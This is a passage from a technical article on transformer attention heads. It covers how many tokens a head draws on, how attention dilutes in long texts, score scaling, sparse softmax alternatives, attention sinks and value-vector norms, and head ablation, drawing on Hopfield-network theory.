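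*Tactic* describes retrieval heads as spreading their attention weight fairly evenly, unlike streaming heads, where a few tokens dominate. The "Galápagos" query fits this description, but the search for one fact doesn't. *Tactic* also gives an example of how much a head can vary. In the output "The Answer is …", the token "Answer" attends to far fewer tokens than "is", because producing the answer requires the wider context.

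Nguyen and Nguyen measured this variation as the standard deviation of the page count divided by its mean. It was 0.74 across the groups of heads in one layer and 0.53 across steps for the same group. The number of pages a group needs therefore varies substantially from token to token, though less than it varies between groups.

Many heads also attend to both nearby and distant tokens. Oskin examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 excerpts from novels, each with 2,048 tokens. Sinks received 60% of the total attention weight. Of the rest, about half went to the current token and the 64 before it, and another 18% went to content words farther back. Only 191 heads were almost purely local, while 674 mixed local and distant attention.

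These results differ partly because the papers define "local" differently. Oskin uses it to mean within 64 tokens, while Zhou and colleagues use it to mean within 8,192, four times the length of Oskin's excerpts. A head that attends to the beginning of one of these excerpts can therefore be local by Zhou and colleagues' definition but not by Oskin's.

Oskin also looked for heads that help predict the next word by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what followed it. The search picked 16 heads on each half of the novels. Thirteen were picked both times, all in layers 15 to 22 of the model's 32, counting from 0. This group is much smaller than the group of heads that put some weight on distant tokens.

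Some newer models have architectures that limit some heads to nearby tokens. In the models in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), three of every four layers attend only to the last 512 tokens, and the rest have full attention. A head in a limited layer has a coverage count of at most 461 however long the text is, because that is the count when all 512 weights are equal.

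## What makes a head draw on few tokens or many?

A head draws on few tokens when their scores are far enough above the rest. With softmax, the lead one token needs to receive most of the weight grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so a lead that is large enough in a short text can be too small in a long one. Training determines how large the leads become. The function that turns scores into weights also matters, because some alternatives to softmax give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero.

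### How large a lead one token needs

Suppose one token's scaled score is g higher than the scores of the other N − 1 tokens, which are all equal. The token's weight is then

p = e^g / (e^g + N − 1).

This is at least 0.90 if e^g is at least nine times N − 1, so the token needs a lead of

g ≥ ln(9(N − 1)).

The required lead is 8.4 for 512 tokens and 14.0 for 128,000, growing by about 0.69 each time the text doubles in length. These are differences between scaled scores, so in a head with 64-entry keys the inner products before scaling must differ by eight times as much, about 67 and 112.

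A group of m tokens with equal scores needs a smaller lead than a single token does to hold 0.90 of the total weight, namely ln(9(N − m)/m). For 16 tokens out of 512, the required lead is 5.6. If the rivals' scores vary, the highest ones matter most because the softmax sums exponentials. For normally distributed rivals with a standard deviation of 1, a single token's lead over the average rival must be about 0.5 larger than the formula gives.

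The lengths of the query and the keys also limit how large the lead can be. If all have length 8 and β is 1/8, a key identical to the query scores 8 more than keys perpendicular to it. That lead gives the identical key at least 0.90 of the weight only in texts of up to about 330 tokens. The largest possible lead is 16, when all the other keys point the opposite way, and it is enough for texts of up to about 987,000 tokens.

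Training can raise the limit by making the query and key vectors longer, for example by increasing the gain of layer normalisation, the step that rescales each token's vector. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* notes that changing this gain has the same effect as changing β. In its experiments, learning became unstable when layer normalisation was switched off. But whatever the limit is, the largest weight falls close to zero in a long enough text.

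### Dilution in long texts

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this dilution in a model with 0.6 billion parameters in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained the model on collections of 256 documents to output the code of the document that answers a question. On questions from the search dataset MS MARCO, it identified the right document 95.8% of the time when given 500 documents (about 45,000 tokens), but 0.2% of the time when given 10,000 (about a million tokens).

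In one of the later layers, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew, while the size of the output barely changed. The number of competing documents probably doesn't explain such a large fall by itself. If the right document's lead in attention score stayed fixed, 20 times as many competitors would lower a weight of 0.91 to about 0.34. The lead probably shrank too, since a larger collection contains more documents that resemble the right one. Indeed, individual heads gave the right document the highest score less often in larger collections, but still more often than the model named it.

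### Scaling the scores with text length

One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes Scalable-Softmax, which uses the factor s ln N, where N is the number of tokens and each head learns its own s. The next table shows how logarithmic scaling affects a token whose rivals all have the same score. Going from 512 to 128,000 tokens multiplies the token's score lead by ln 128,000 / ln 512, or 1.89.

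| Lead at 512 tokens | Weight at 512 | Weight at 128,000, no scaling | Weight at 128,000, logarithmic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.43 | 0.90 | 0.035 | 0.98 |
| 7.08 | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.83 |
| 5.00 | 0.23 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

A token gets about half the weight when its lead is ln N. With logarithmic scaling, a token with a lead above ln N gains weight as the text grows, and one with a smaller lead loses weight, though much more slowly than without scaling.

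Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* that, in a simplified model, the multiplier on the scores should grow as the logarithm of the number of tokens, N. The model uses the token vectors, rescaled to length 1, as queries, keys and values, and any two different tokens have the same inner product ρ. Each token therefore scores 1 with itself and ρ with every other token, a lead of 1 − ρ. Multiplying the scores by γ ln N increases the lead to γ(1 − ρ) ln N, which is above the dividing line of ln N when γ exceeds 1/(1 − ρ).

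Below that threshold, attention becomes uniform as the text grows, and without a residual connection, a single layer maps all tokens to the same direction. Above it, each token attends only to itself, and the layer leaves the tokens unchanged. Equal inner products are unrealistic because they require at least as many dimensions as tokens. A second theorem covers inner products that vary within a range and gives separate thresholds for the two outcomes. Chen and colleagues expect attention to be useful near the transition, where a token can attend to a few others.

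A competing analysis treats the scores as normally distributed random numbers and finds that a factor of about √(ln N) is enough. The highest of N such scores is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, so its lead over the mean grows with N even without scaling. Chen and colleagues object that this model leaves out the relative position of the two tokens being scored, which affects scores in ordinary attention.

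Qwen and SWAN-GPT reportedly use logarithmic scaling, while YaRN uses the square of the logarithm. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) tested scaling choices on a model that had to find a hidden item in a long text. Without scaling, the model did poorly on texts longer than those it was trained on. A constant factor of 1.5 helped, and a factor that grew with the logarithm of the token's position helped more.

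Logarithmic scaling also helped in Gollapudi and colleagues' document search. They let some layers attend to only selected documents as well, which reduces N itself. Together, these changes raised accuracy at a million tokens from 0.2% to 20.0%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model built from the same base model. Scaling cannot help when a wrong document has the highest score, because it widens that document's lead.

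*SharpDraft* (2026) distinguishes the same two influences, the number of keys and the contrast between the top keys and the rest. It derives a rule for scaling queries that keeps the top keys' total weight constant under certain assumptions. The rule is for small draft models, which guess the next tokens for a larger model to check. The larger model accepts fewer of these guesses as the output gets longer.

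### When the heads of a small BERT became selective

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* tracked coverage counts while training BERT-small, the same type of model in which it tested Gaussian heads. Training on 128-token texts took 1.45 million steps, or about four days on one graphics processor.

For roughly the first 9,000 steps, the heads averaged over most of the text, which puts them in class I. Between steps 9,000 and 10,000, still within the first 0.7% of training, the loss dropped sharply and many middle-layer heads moved to class IV, where the median count is at most four tokens. Most heads settled in class II or IV and then hardly changed. Heads in the last layers kept learning after the loss dropped and moved towards class III.

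The timing does not show that selective heads caused the drop in loss. The researchers asked whether the switch was useful or an artefact that might be harmful. They looked at the gradients that pass through the softmax to find out whether the heads could still learn after the switch.

### Why gradients fade when one weight dominates

The softmax Jacobian contains the derivative of each weight p_i with respect to each score s_j. This derivative is p_i(1 − p_i) when i and j are the same token and −p_i p_j when they are different. The training signal passes through this matrix on its way to the query and key matrices. If one weight is 0.99, its derivative with respect to its own score is 0.0099, and no other entry is larger in magnitude. If one weight is exactly 1, all entries are zero.

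The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures the overall size of the matrix. If m tokens share the weight equally, it is √(m − 1)/m. These are some values for 128 tokens:

| Weights | Norm of the Jacobian |
|---|---|
| Two tokens have 0.50 each | 0.50 |
| Ten have 0.10 each | 0.30 |
| All equal | 0.09 |
| One has 0.90, the rest share 0.10 | 0.09 |
| One has 0.99, the rest share 0.01 | 0.01 |

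The researchers found the largest gradients in classes II and III, while gradients vanished in class IV when a head was close to a single pattern. This helps explain why class IV heads changed so little after step 10,000. Learning stalls when one token dominates, not whenever a head uses few tokens. At 128 tokens, class IV also includes heads that split their weight between two, three or four tokens, and an equal split of that kind gives the largest gradient norms of all.

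The gradient fades only for the attention scores. The value vector of a token with a weight near 1 still receives almost the full gradient, so the head can keep changing what it copies after it has stopped changing which tokens it attends to.

### Why training favours a single token

Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, asked whether heads become selective because the task requires it. Their model has only two trainable parts, a list of scores and a list of value vectors. It outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by the softmax of the scores, and a logistic loss rewards outputs that point in a fixed target direction. With suitable values, any set of weights can drive the loss towards zero, so the task does not favour a selective solution.

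Let u_i be the inner product of value i with the target direction. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the values and scores change at these rates, up to a common factor in each:

- u_i grows in proportion to p_i.
- s_i changes in proportion to p_i(u_i − ū), where ū is the average of all u_j weighted by p_j.

A token's value improves faster when the token has more weight, and its score rises when its value is better than average, which increases its weight. The rate at which the score rises comes directly from the softmax Jacobian. Biologists use similar equations, called replicator dynamics, to describe how variants that are fitter than average spread through a population.

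When training starts from equal weights, the token with the largest initial u_i ends up with all the weight. Varre and colleagues proved this for the logistic loss, but their bound on the other weights decreases only with the logarithm of training time, because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls. With squared error, the gradient vanishes sooner, and the weights generally stop changing before one of them reaches 1. The effect also requires training the scores and values together, and it did not appear when a sigmoid, which treats each score separately, replaced the softmax.

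Varre and colleagues then trained small transformers to classify texts in which every token reveals the right class. A model with one layer and one head still concentrated on few tokens, so changing a single token could easily reverse its answer. Reversing the answer became harder as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens. They also see the process as one possible origin of attention sinks.

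### How heads come to differ

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses several heads that learn together. In its model, one token in each sequence carries a signal and the others are pure noise. The signal is a mixture of a few hidden directions, in proportions that vary between sequences. Each head scores the tokens with one learned vector, and the plain average of the heads' outputs must reproduce the signal token.

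All heads learn in two phases. They first align quickly with the average signal and remain nearly identical. They begin to differ only after a time that grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions, D. In a simulation with D = 10,000, the heads learned the average direction by about time 1 and separated at about time 10. They then learned the remaining directions one after another, starting with the direction in which the signal varies most. The researchers conjecture that the separation becomes a sharp transition as D grows, and their simulations support this.

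The long plateau and sudden change in the theory resemble BERT-small's training history. This is only suggestive, because the theory describes a single layer without residual connections and measures which direction each head has learned, not how many tokens it uses.

The model also suggests why some heads stay broad. Softmax weights add up to 1, so a head that finds no match in a sequence still returns an average of irrelevant tokens, which adds noise to the final output. Rescaling each head's output by a learned constant does not solve this, because the same head may be useful for the next sequence. Two other functions do better. Softmax-1 adds a constant to the denominator, so a head's total weight can fall below 1. Bayes-softmax normalises across all heads, so the most confident ones count most, and it can reach the lowest possible error in this model. Trained heads focused more on the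 one relevant token with either function than with ordinary softmax.

Sagitova and colleagues note that surplus heads are not always harmful. In earlier models of in-context regression, where a network infers a linear rule from examples, their effect disappears in the limit.

### Functions that give exact zeros

Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

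p_i = max(0, s_i − τ).

To find τ, one sorts the scores and finds the largest κ for which 1 + κ times the κ-th highest score exceeds the sum of the κ highest scores. The threshold τ is that sum minus 1, all divided by κ. For the scores 1, 0.5 and 0, κ is 2 and τ is 0.25, so the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Since κ is the exact number of tokens in the average, counting them requires no cut-off like 0.90.

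α-entmax is a family of functions that includes softmax at α = 1 and sparsemax at α = 2. For α above 1, a token gets all the weight if it leads every other token by at least 1/(α − 1), which is 1 for sparsemax and 2 for α = 1.5. The required lead does not depend on N. Against equal rivals, sparsemax gives a token 0.90 of the weight at a lead of about 0.9, whether the text has 512 tokens or 128,000.

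In real texts, however, the highest competing score tends to rise as the number of tokens grows, so length still matters. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) therefore combines α-entmax with a learned, context-dependent scaling of the scores. Exact zeros also have a drawback in training, because a token with zero weight passes no gradient to its score unless the score is exactly at the threshold.

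In *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) replaced softmax with sparsemax in the Hopfield update. They found an energy that the new update lowers and proved a tighter bound on the retrieval error. One step of the update is sparsemax attention, which doesn't automatically save computation because a head must still compute every score to determine which weights are zero.

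Santos and colleagues proved that such networks can retrieve a pattern exactly. A pattern that is not an average of the others is a fixed point if and only if its separation Δ is at least 1/((α − 1)β). In the earlier example with three patterns, x_1 has a separation of 0.04, so it is a fixed point under sparsemax when β is at least 25, and under α = 1.5 when β is at least 50. Under softmax, x_1 and x_2 have separate fixed points only when β is above 50, and these never coincide with the patterns.

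### The handwritten-digit experiment

Santos and colleagues also used α = 1.5 in their comparison of networks that store handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The table shows the percentage of queries that ended in a state drawing on each number of stored images, again counting only weights above 0.01 for softmax.

| β | Images in the final state | Softmax (α = 1) | α = 1.5 | Sparsemax (α = 2) |
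|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.5 | 69.2 | 88.1 |
| 0.1 | 2–10 | 11.0 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| 0.1 | More than 10 | 85.5 | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 97.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 2–10 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | More than 10 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The function matters a lot at β = 0.1 and very little at β = 1, where the leads are ten times larger for the same state. These β values do not apply directly to an attention head, because their effect depends on the lengths of the image vectors.

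A network can still select several patterns when some of its weights are exactly zero. Normmax, another sparse function, tends to give nearly equal weights to the patterns it keeps. At β = 0.1 and its highest setting, it ended with one image for 51.4% of queries and two for 31.4%. The number of patterns can also be chosen in advance. A function designed to return four patterns did so for 80.0% of queries at β = 0.1 and 99.3% at β = 1.

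In the follow-up paper *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks*, Santos, Niculae and colleagues (2024) had networks recall a set of stored images one by one, with a penalty for repeats. The networks recalled a smaller share of distinct images as the set grew, most noticeably with softmax, and a larger share as β increased. So the number of stored patterns affects repeated retrieval as well as a single attention pass.

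### Which causes apply to large models?

The score-gap formula follows from the definition of softmax, so it holds for a head of any size. How quickly attention dilutes in a particular model has to be measured, because it depends on the leads its heads have learned and on how similar the competing tokens are.

The effect of training is less certain. Varre and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention. Other researchers had trained both models with matching settings and computation. On random text samples, the softmax heads gave a significantly larger share of their attention to the highest-scoring token. This agrees with the theory, but part of the difference may come from the functions themselves, because the sigmoid levels off at 1 for high scores while the exponential in softmax keeps growing.

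Their theorem also assumes that the scores can vary freely and are trained towards one fixed target. A real head computes its scores from query and key matrices shared across all tokens and texts, and different queries may need different tokens. The broad first layers of BERT and Llama show that long training does not make every head selective. Of the training studies described here, only the BERT-small run tracked coverage counts over time, and it used a model with 48 heads and texts of 128 tokens.

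## What does the softmax mass count fail to show?

The softmax mass count doesn't show how much each token adds to the output, whether repeated updates would converge, or whether the model needs the head. A head with a count of 1 can find the answer to a question or return almost nothing.

### Attention sinks

A head must assign all its attention weight even when nothing in the text is relevant. Trained heads often put most of it on an attention sink, such as the first token or a full stop, whose value vector is usually small. The head then adds almost nothing to the residual stream, which researchers call a no-op. If the sink has at least 0.90 of the weight, the coverage count is 1, the same as for a head that retrieves one relevant word.

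Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of characters. After any of three trigger characters, the next character repeated the one before the trigger. After any other character, the next one followed fixed probabilities that depended only on the current character. The feed-forward network learned the probabilities, and the head learned to copy. At a trigger, the head attended to the preceding character. At other characters, it attended mainly to the start token, which had the smallest value vector. The same head would have a small count in both cases, although it retrieves something useful only at the triggers.

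Guo and colleagues trace sinks to a feedback loop in training. If the model predicts well without the head, softmax weight shifts to the token whose value does the least harm, and the extra weight pushes that value closer to zero. The causal mask makes the first token more likely to become the sink. When they replaced softmax with ReLU, whose weights need not sum to 1, their toy model developed neither sinks nor small sink values. In layer 24 of the language model OLMo-7B, the average weight on the first token and full stops rose above 0.9 during training, while their values shrank. A later survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), confirms that sinks have small values in several kinds of model but describes the cause as still unclear.

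Complete no-ops are less common than the total weight on sinks suggests. Sinks received 60% of the attention weight in Oskin's study of Mistral-7B, yet the median head put at least 90% of its weight on sinks for only 3.8% of queries. This share was below 0.4% for a quarter of the heads and above 22.6% for another quarter. Oskin also defines sinks broadly, as the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token excerpt, all newlines and any token with more than 5% of the excerpt's attention. Some of the 60% may therefore have gone to ordinary content.

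The 40% of attention weight that does not go to sinks is unevenly distributed, and 323 heads carry half of it. About 17% of this non-sink weight goes to function words, such as "the", at least 65 tokens back. Oskin regards these words as anchors that absorb weight without supplying anything the query needs. In the two layers Oskin tested, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over its last 64 tokens hurt the model more than removing the head, so sink weight is not a substitute for a broad average.

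A partial sink distorts the count in the same way as any other dominant token with a long tail. If 511 other tokens share the remaining weight equally, raising the sink's weight from 0.60 to 0.90 reduces the count from 385 to 1.

One way to correct the count is to remove the sink and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, which gives 460 in this example whatever the sink's weight. But if the sink had 99% of the weight, the new count would describe only how the head spreads the remaining 1%, so the corrected count needs the sink's share next to it. Removing only the first token may not be enough, since full stops also act as sinks in OLMo and the first newline does in Mistral-7B.

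### Sinks that contribute to the output

A head that puts nearly all its weight on a sink is not necessarily inactive. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, derived a test based on the length of the sink's value. If a token has a weight of at least 1 − ε and the head's output is no longer than δ, the token's value can be no longer than

(δ + εV)/(1 − ε),

where V is the length of the longest value. With a weight of 0.90, an output length of 0.05 and V = 1, the limit is 0.17. A sink with a longer value than this would produce a longer output.

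Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink in the image model DINOv2-G. Many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. Others, in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length, and their heads added nearly the same vector to every part of the image, which the researchers call broadcasting. Setting the small value vectors to zero hardly changed the model's final representations, but removing the broadcast contributions did change them.

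Models that read both images and text show a similar contrast. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured sinks among the image tokens. In model families with full attention, these sinks took 29–77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3–16% of the output vector's length, and removing them barely changed its direction. But in Gemma-4, some layers attend only to a limited window and cannot reach the sink in the text. The image sinks in those layers had value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output's direction substantially.

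A value vector with a small norm can still matter because of its direction. *Contribution Weights* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the value vector of the first token, the attention sink, has a cosine of about −0.2 with the other value vectors, which have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. The sink therefore partly cancels the combined contribution of many tokens with small weights. Perplexity rose steadily as the researchers shrank the sink's value vector towards zero, so the sink does more than absorb attention weight.

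The paper approximates the length of a head's output as

√(a²v² + 2a(1 − a)γ + (1 − a)²κ²),

where a is the sink's weight, v the length of its value, κ the average length of the other values and γ their average inner product with the sink's value. For example, let κ = 1, v = 0.5 and γ = −0.1. The output is then shortest, at 0.41, when the sink has 0.76 of the weight. At a weight of 1 it is 0.5. If 511 other tokens share the remaining 0.24 equally, the coverage count is 300. The head would thus be in class I, with the heads that average over most of the text, at the point where it adds the least.

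### A Hopfield network with a no-op pattern

The Hopfield update in its original form has no way to return nothing, because its weights also sum to 1. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Efficient Hopfield Layers for Large Transformer-Based Models*, added an extra pattern to represent everything irrelevant to the query. This pattern has an inner product of zero with every query, so its exponential is always 1. The weights of the ordinary patterns become

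p_i = exp(β x_iᵀξ) / (1 + Σ exp(β x_jᵀξ)).

The Softmax-1 function includes an extra pattern that takes weight but adds nothing to the output, and each update still lowers an energy. If a head has three tokens with scaled scores of −3, each gets a weight of 0.04 instead of the 0.33 it would get under ordinary softmax, and most of the weight goes to the extra pattern.

The coverage count needs adjusting for such a head. Those three weights sum to 0.13, so they never reach 0.90. In the "the cat slept" example, the sum of the two largest weights falls from 0.91 to 0.83, which raises the count from 2 to 3 although the scores are unchanged. One can instead count the tokens that hold 90% of the total weight on real tokens, and report that total weight separately.

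Hu and colleagues tested the function in the language models BERT and OPT, an image model and a Hopfield-based model, where it reduced two measures of extreme activations by more than 20% on average. A state at zero is not generally a fixed point, although they describe the extra pattern as a minimum of the energy. A zero state gives every pattern the same weight, so the next update moves it towards the patterns' mean unless that mean is zero. The model shows how one update can return almost nothing, but it doesn't guarantee an attractor at zero.

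### The length and direction of values

Suppose a head gives 0.92 of its weight to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.08 to a token whose value vector has length 5. The coverage count is 1, which leaves out the second token. But the second token contributes a vector of length 0.40, more than four times as long as the first token's contribution of 0.092.

*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) warned that differences in the length of value vectors make attention weights misleading, and suggested rescaling all value vectors to the same length. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) left the model unchanged and measured each token's contribution as its attention weight times the length of its value vector after multiplication by the output matrix.

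They applied this measure to BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gives large weights to punctuation and to two special tokens, one at the start of the input and one that separates passages, but these tokens contributed little. For the separator, the weight and the value's length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the values tended to be shorter where the weights were larger. BERT also gives common words shorter values, which reduces their influence. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its value, but only 0.06 with its weight.

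*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* counted BERT's softmax weights without considering which tokens received them, so class IV can include heads that attend mostly to separator tokens as well as heads that retrieve a few words.

A norm-weighted count corrects for value length. Each token's share is the length of its contribution divided by the sum of these lengths over all tokens, and the count is the fewest tokens whose shares add up to at least 0.90. In the example above, the shares are 0.19 and 0.81, so the count rises from 1 to 2.

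This correction still ignores direction, so it misses that two long contributions can cancel. *Contribution Weights* therefore multiplies the attention weight by the length of the token's value vector relative to the output vector, and by the cosine between the two vectors. The results sum to 1 across the tokens of a head, but some can be negative.

The researchers tested how well parts of this product explain the whole in Llama-3.1-8B. Here they compared each value with the combined output of all the heads in a layer. The table shows the share of the variance in contributions that each part explains:

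| Part of the product | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8% | 45% |
| Weight × relative length | 16% | 58% |
| Weight × cosine | 61% | 83% |
| Relative length × cosine | 73% | 2% |

The softmax weight alone explains almost none of the first token's contribution. For other tokens, it explains nearly half of the contribution, and direction adds more to the explanation than length does.

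The researchers also ranked tokens by different measures and removed their values in four language models. Removing the tokens with the largest contributions hurt predictions more than removing those with the largest weights, and removing those with the smallest contributions hurt less. They left sinks out of this comparison because deleting sinks damages a model regardless of their content.

A coverage count of signed contributions is hard to interpret. If three tokens contribute 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5, the first alone exceeds 0.90, even though the other two change the output. The researchers avoided this problem by ranking tokens by absolute value, but that ranking doesn't show which tokens cancel.

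### Several tokens with the same value

If ten tokens with identical values share all the weight equally, the coverage count is 9. The output is the same as if one of them had all the weight, so the head has retrieved one piece of information.

This happens in the first layer of Llama models. Their rotary position embeddings change queries and keys but not values, so every occurrence of "the" has the same value there. The high counts in that layer therefore overstate how many different values the heads combine. Sinks can also have similar values. In the models that read images and text, the image sinks' values had a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.8 with the text sink's value.

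The softmax mass count treats tokens with nearly identical values as separate patterns. Adding their weights together before counting would correct for this, but the result would depend on how similar two values must be to count as one.

### Medians and masks

Guo and colleagues found a head with the kind of split behaviour that a median can hide. The head, in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, attends mainly to a sink on Wikipedia articles but not on GitHub code. Setting its values to zero greatly worsened predictions for code and barely affected those for Wikipedia.

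The choice of texts can also change which layers appear inactive. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, ranked the heads of an OLMo-2 model by their average weight on the first token and flagged the top 15%. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the flagged heads were mostly in later layers. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, many were in early layers. The cut-off that flagged 15% of heads was 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA. When they ranked heads by the length of their output vectors instead, the cut-offs and the layers of the flagged heads varied much less with the choice of texts.

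Dividing each count by the number of visible tokens corrects for the causal mask, except for the earliest queries. A head that always selects one token is in class II when two to seven tokens are visible, in class III when 8 to 31 are visible, and in class IV only when at least 32 are visible. One can leave out the first 31 positions or report the counts separately by position.

### Basins and stability

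The count from one pass doesn't identify the fixed point that further updates would reach, as the earlier example with 64 perpendicular keys showed. It also doesn't show whether that point is stable, or how far the query could be moved and still converge to it.

For example, a head might have 64-entry keys, β = 1/8 and two visible tokens whose keys have length 8. A query halfway between the keys gives each token a weight of 0.50, so the count is 2. If the angle between the keys is 30 degrees, the midpoint is a stable fixed point, and each update roughly halves a small displacement. If the keys are perpendicular, the midpoint is a saddle. A small displacement towards one key then grows about fourfold with each update at first, and the updates eventually put more than 0.999 of the weight on that key.

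The first query is at a group fixed point, and the second lies between two separate patterns. Their softmax weights are identical, so no measure based only on those weights can distinguish them. Larger counts are ambiguous in the same way, because a query can give equal weight to 16 near-copies of one key or to 16 unrelated keys.

Distinguishing these cases requires running the Hopfield update on the head's keys and query until the state settles, then checking stability with the Jacobian. The Jacobian has to be computed from the softmax weights at the settled state, because the original query is usually not at a fixed point. Repeating the process from slightly altered queries roughly indicates the size of the basin.

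### Which tokens the head uses and whether the model needs it

The count doesn't show which tokens receive the weight, so two heads can both have a count of 1 while one attends to the answer to a question and the other to the start token. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 16 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B by the average weight that the words of a question give to the answer. Masking these heads reduced the model's ability to answer questions about long texts far more than masking random heads in the same layers did.

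Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used ablation, which means removing a head or setting its output to zero, to find heads that 14 language models could do without. They compared 12 ways of choosing heads and removed the selected ones together during each pass. Choosing heads by their weight on the first token let them remove only 4.6% of the heads while keeping MMLU accuracy within one percentage point of the original. The best other method for each model let them remove 12.2% on average.

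For most models, the best guide to which heads to remove was the average length of a head's output compared with the other heads in its layer. One of the 12 methods chose heads with low attention entropy, which is the closest to choosing those with a small coverage count, but it was not the best method for any model. The researchers didn't try removing high-entropy heads because these often occur in early layers, which tend to be important.

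Ablation is an imperfect check because a head that seems unnecessary on one kind of text may matter on another, as the Llama 2 head shows, and other heads may compensate when only one is missing. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) also points out that ablation can show that a head is important without showing what it does, especially if the head has several functions.

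Many heads have several functions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes an analysis of GPT-2 Small in which only about 10% of heads had a single task. In Mistral-7B, Oskin sorted attention into 12 operations, such as attending to the previous token or to distant content. In the median head, the main operation accounted for only 23% of the non-sink weight.

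### Where the count is useful

The coverage count takes little compute because it uses only the softmax weights from one pass. It is also easy to compare across heads, since the weights always sum to 1. Value lengths are harder to compare across layers. According to Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, a length of 1.0 in Llama-3.2-3B can be the largest in one layer and the smallest in another.

For ordinary words, attention weights may also be a reasonable guide to contributions. In BERT, value lengths within a head typically differed from their average by about 22%. Kobayashi and colleagues found almost no correlation between weight and value length outside the special tokens and punctuation. The largest distortions thus came from a small set of tokens that one can identify and treat separately.

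The count gives a limited guarantee for sparse attention. If a system keeps the tokens that hold 90% of the weight and rescales their weights to sum to 1, the output changes by at most 0.2 times the length of the longest value. In the example with values of length 0.1 and 5, that limit is 1. Dropping the second token changes the output by about 0.4, roughly the length of the output itself. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the values have similar lengths.

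Weight-based measures can also help choose which heads to remove. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, ranked heads by their average weight on the start token. In three models, removing any one of the highest-ranked heads barely changed MMLU accuracy. They then removed 12.5% of the heads in Gemma-3-4B, and its average score on eight tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%. The better of two standard pruning methods lowered it to 59.4%.

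The results were less favourable when Sok and colleagues removed 25% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The average score fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, which was still better than with the other methods. But perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6, compared with 10.8 for one of the standard methods. Sok and colleagues could not have chosen these heads using the coverage count alone, because it doesn't distinguish a head that attends to the start token from one that copies a word.

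The count is better suited to finding heads that simpler or sparser operations could replace, such as the broad heads in BERT's first layer.

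## Do token representations settle into clusters across layers?

In simplified models of a transformer, the tokens of a text gather into clusters as they pass through the layers, and the clusters later merge into one. Tests on GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT also found clusters that last for several layers, but these trained models differ from the theory in other ways. In the theory, depth plays the role of time and all tokens move at once, so the stored patterns change at every step. The theory's metastable clusters are therefore not the same as the metastable states of a single head.

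### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, treat the n tokens of a text as particles that attract one another. Each layer adds a change to the residual stream, like one step in the numerical solution of a differential equation, so they replace the layer number with a continuous time t. Because normalisation controls the length of the vectors, they place every token x_i on the unit sphere, the set of vectors of length 1 in d dimensions.

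In the simplest version, each token vector serves as its own query, key and value. Token i then moves with the velocity

dx_i/dt = P_i(Σ_j A_ij x_j), with A_ij = exp(β x_iᵀx_j) / Σ_k exp(β x_iᵀx_k).

The A_ij are softmax weights. The projection P_i removes the part of the weighted average that points along x_i, so the token moves towards the average while staying on the sphere. The model has one head, no mask and no feed-forward network.

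At any one moment, a token moves downhill in the Hopfield energy, with the current tokens as its stored patterns. But the other tokens are moving too, so the landscape changes under it. Geshkovski and colleagues therefore use an energy for the whole text:

E = (1/(2βn²)) Σ_i Σ_j exp(β x_iᵀx_j).

At β = 1, this energy is 1.36 if all tokens coincide, 0.77 if they split equally between two opposite points, and about 0.5 if they spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that the energy never falls as the tokens move and that it is highest when all tokens share one point. The Hopfield energy falls instead of rising, which is only a difference in sign.

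| | Single head (Hopfield account) | Particle model |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | One query | All tokens |
| Stored patterns | Keys, which stay fixed | The tokens themselves, which move |
| Time | Repeated updates in one head | Depth in the model |
| One step | The average replaces the query | Each token turns towards its average |
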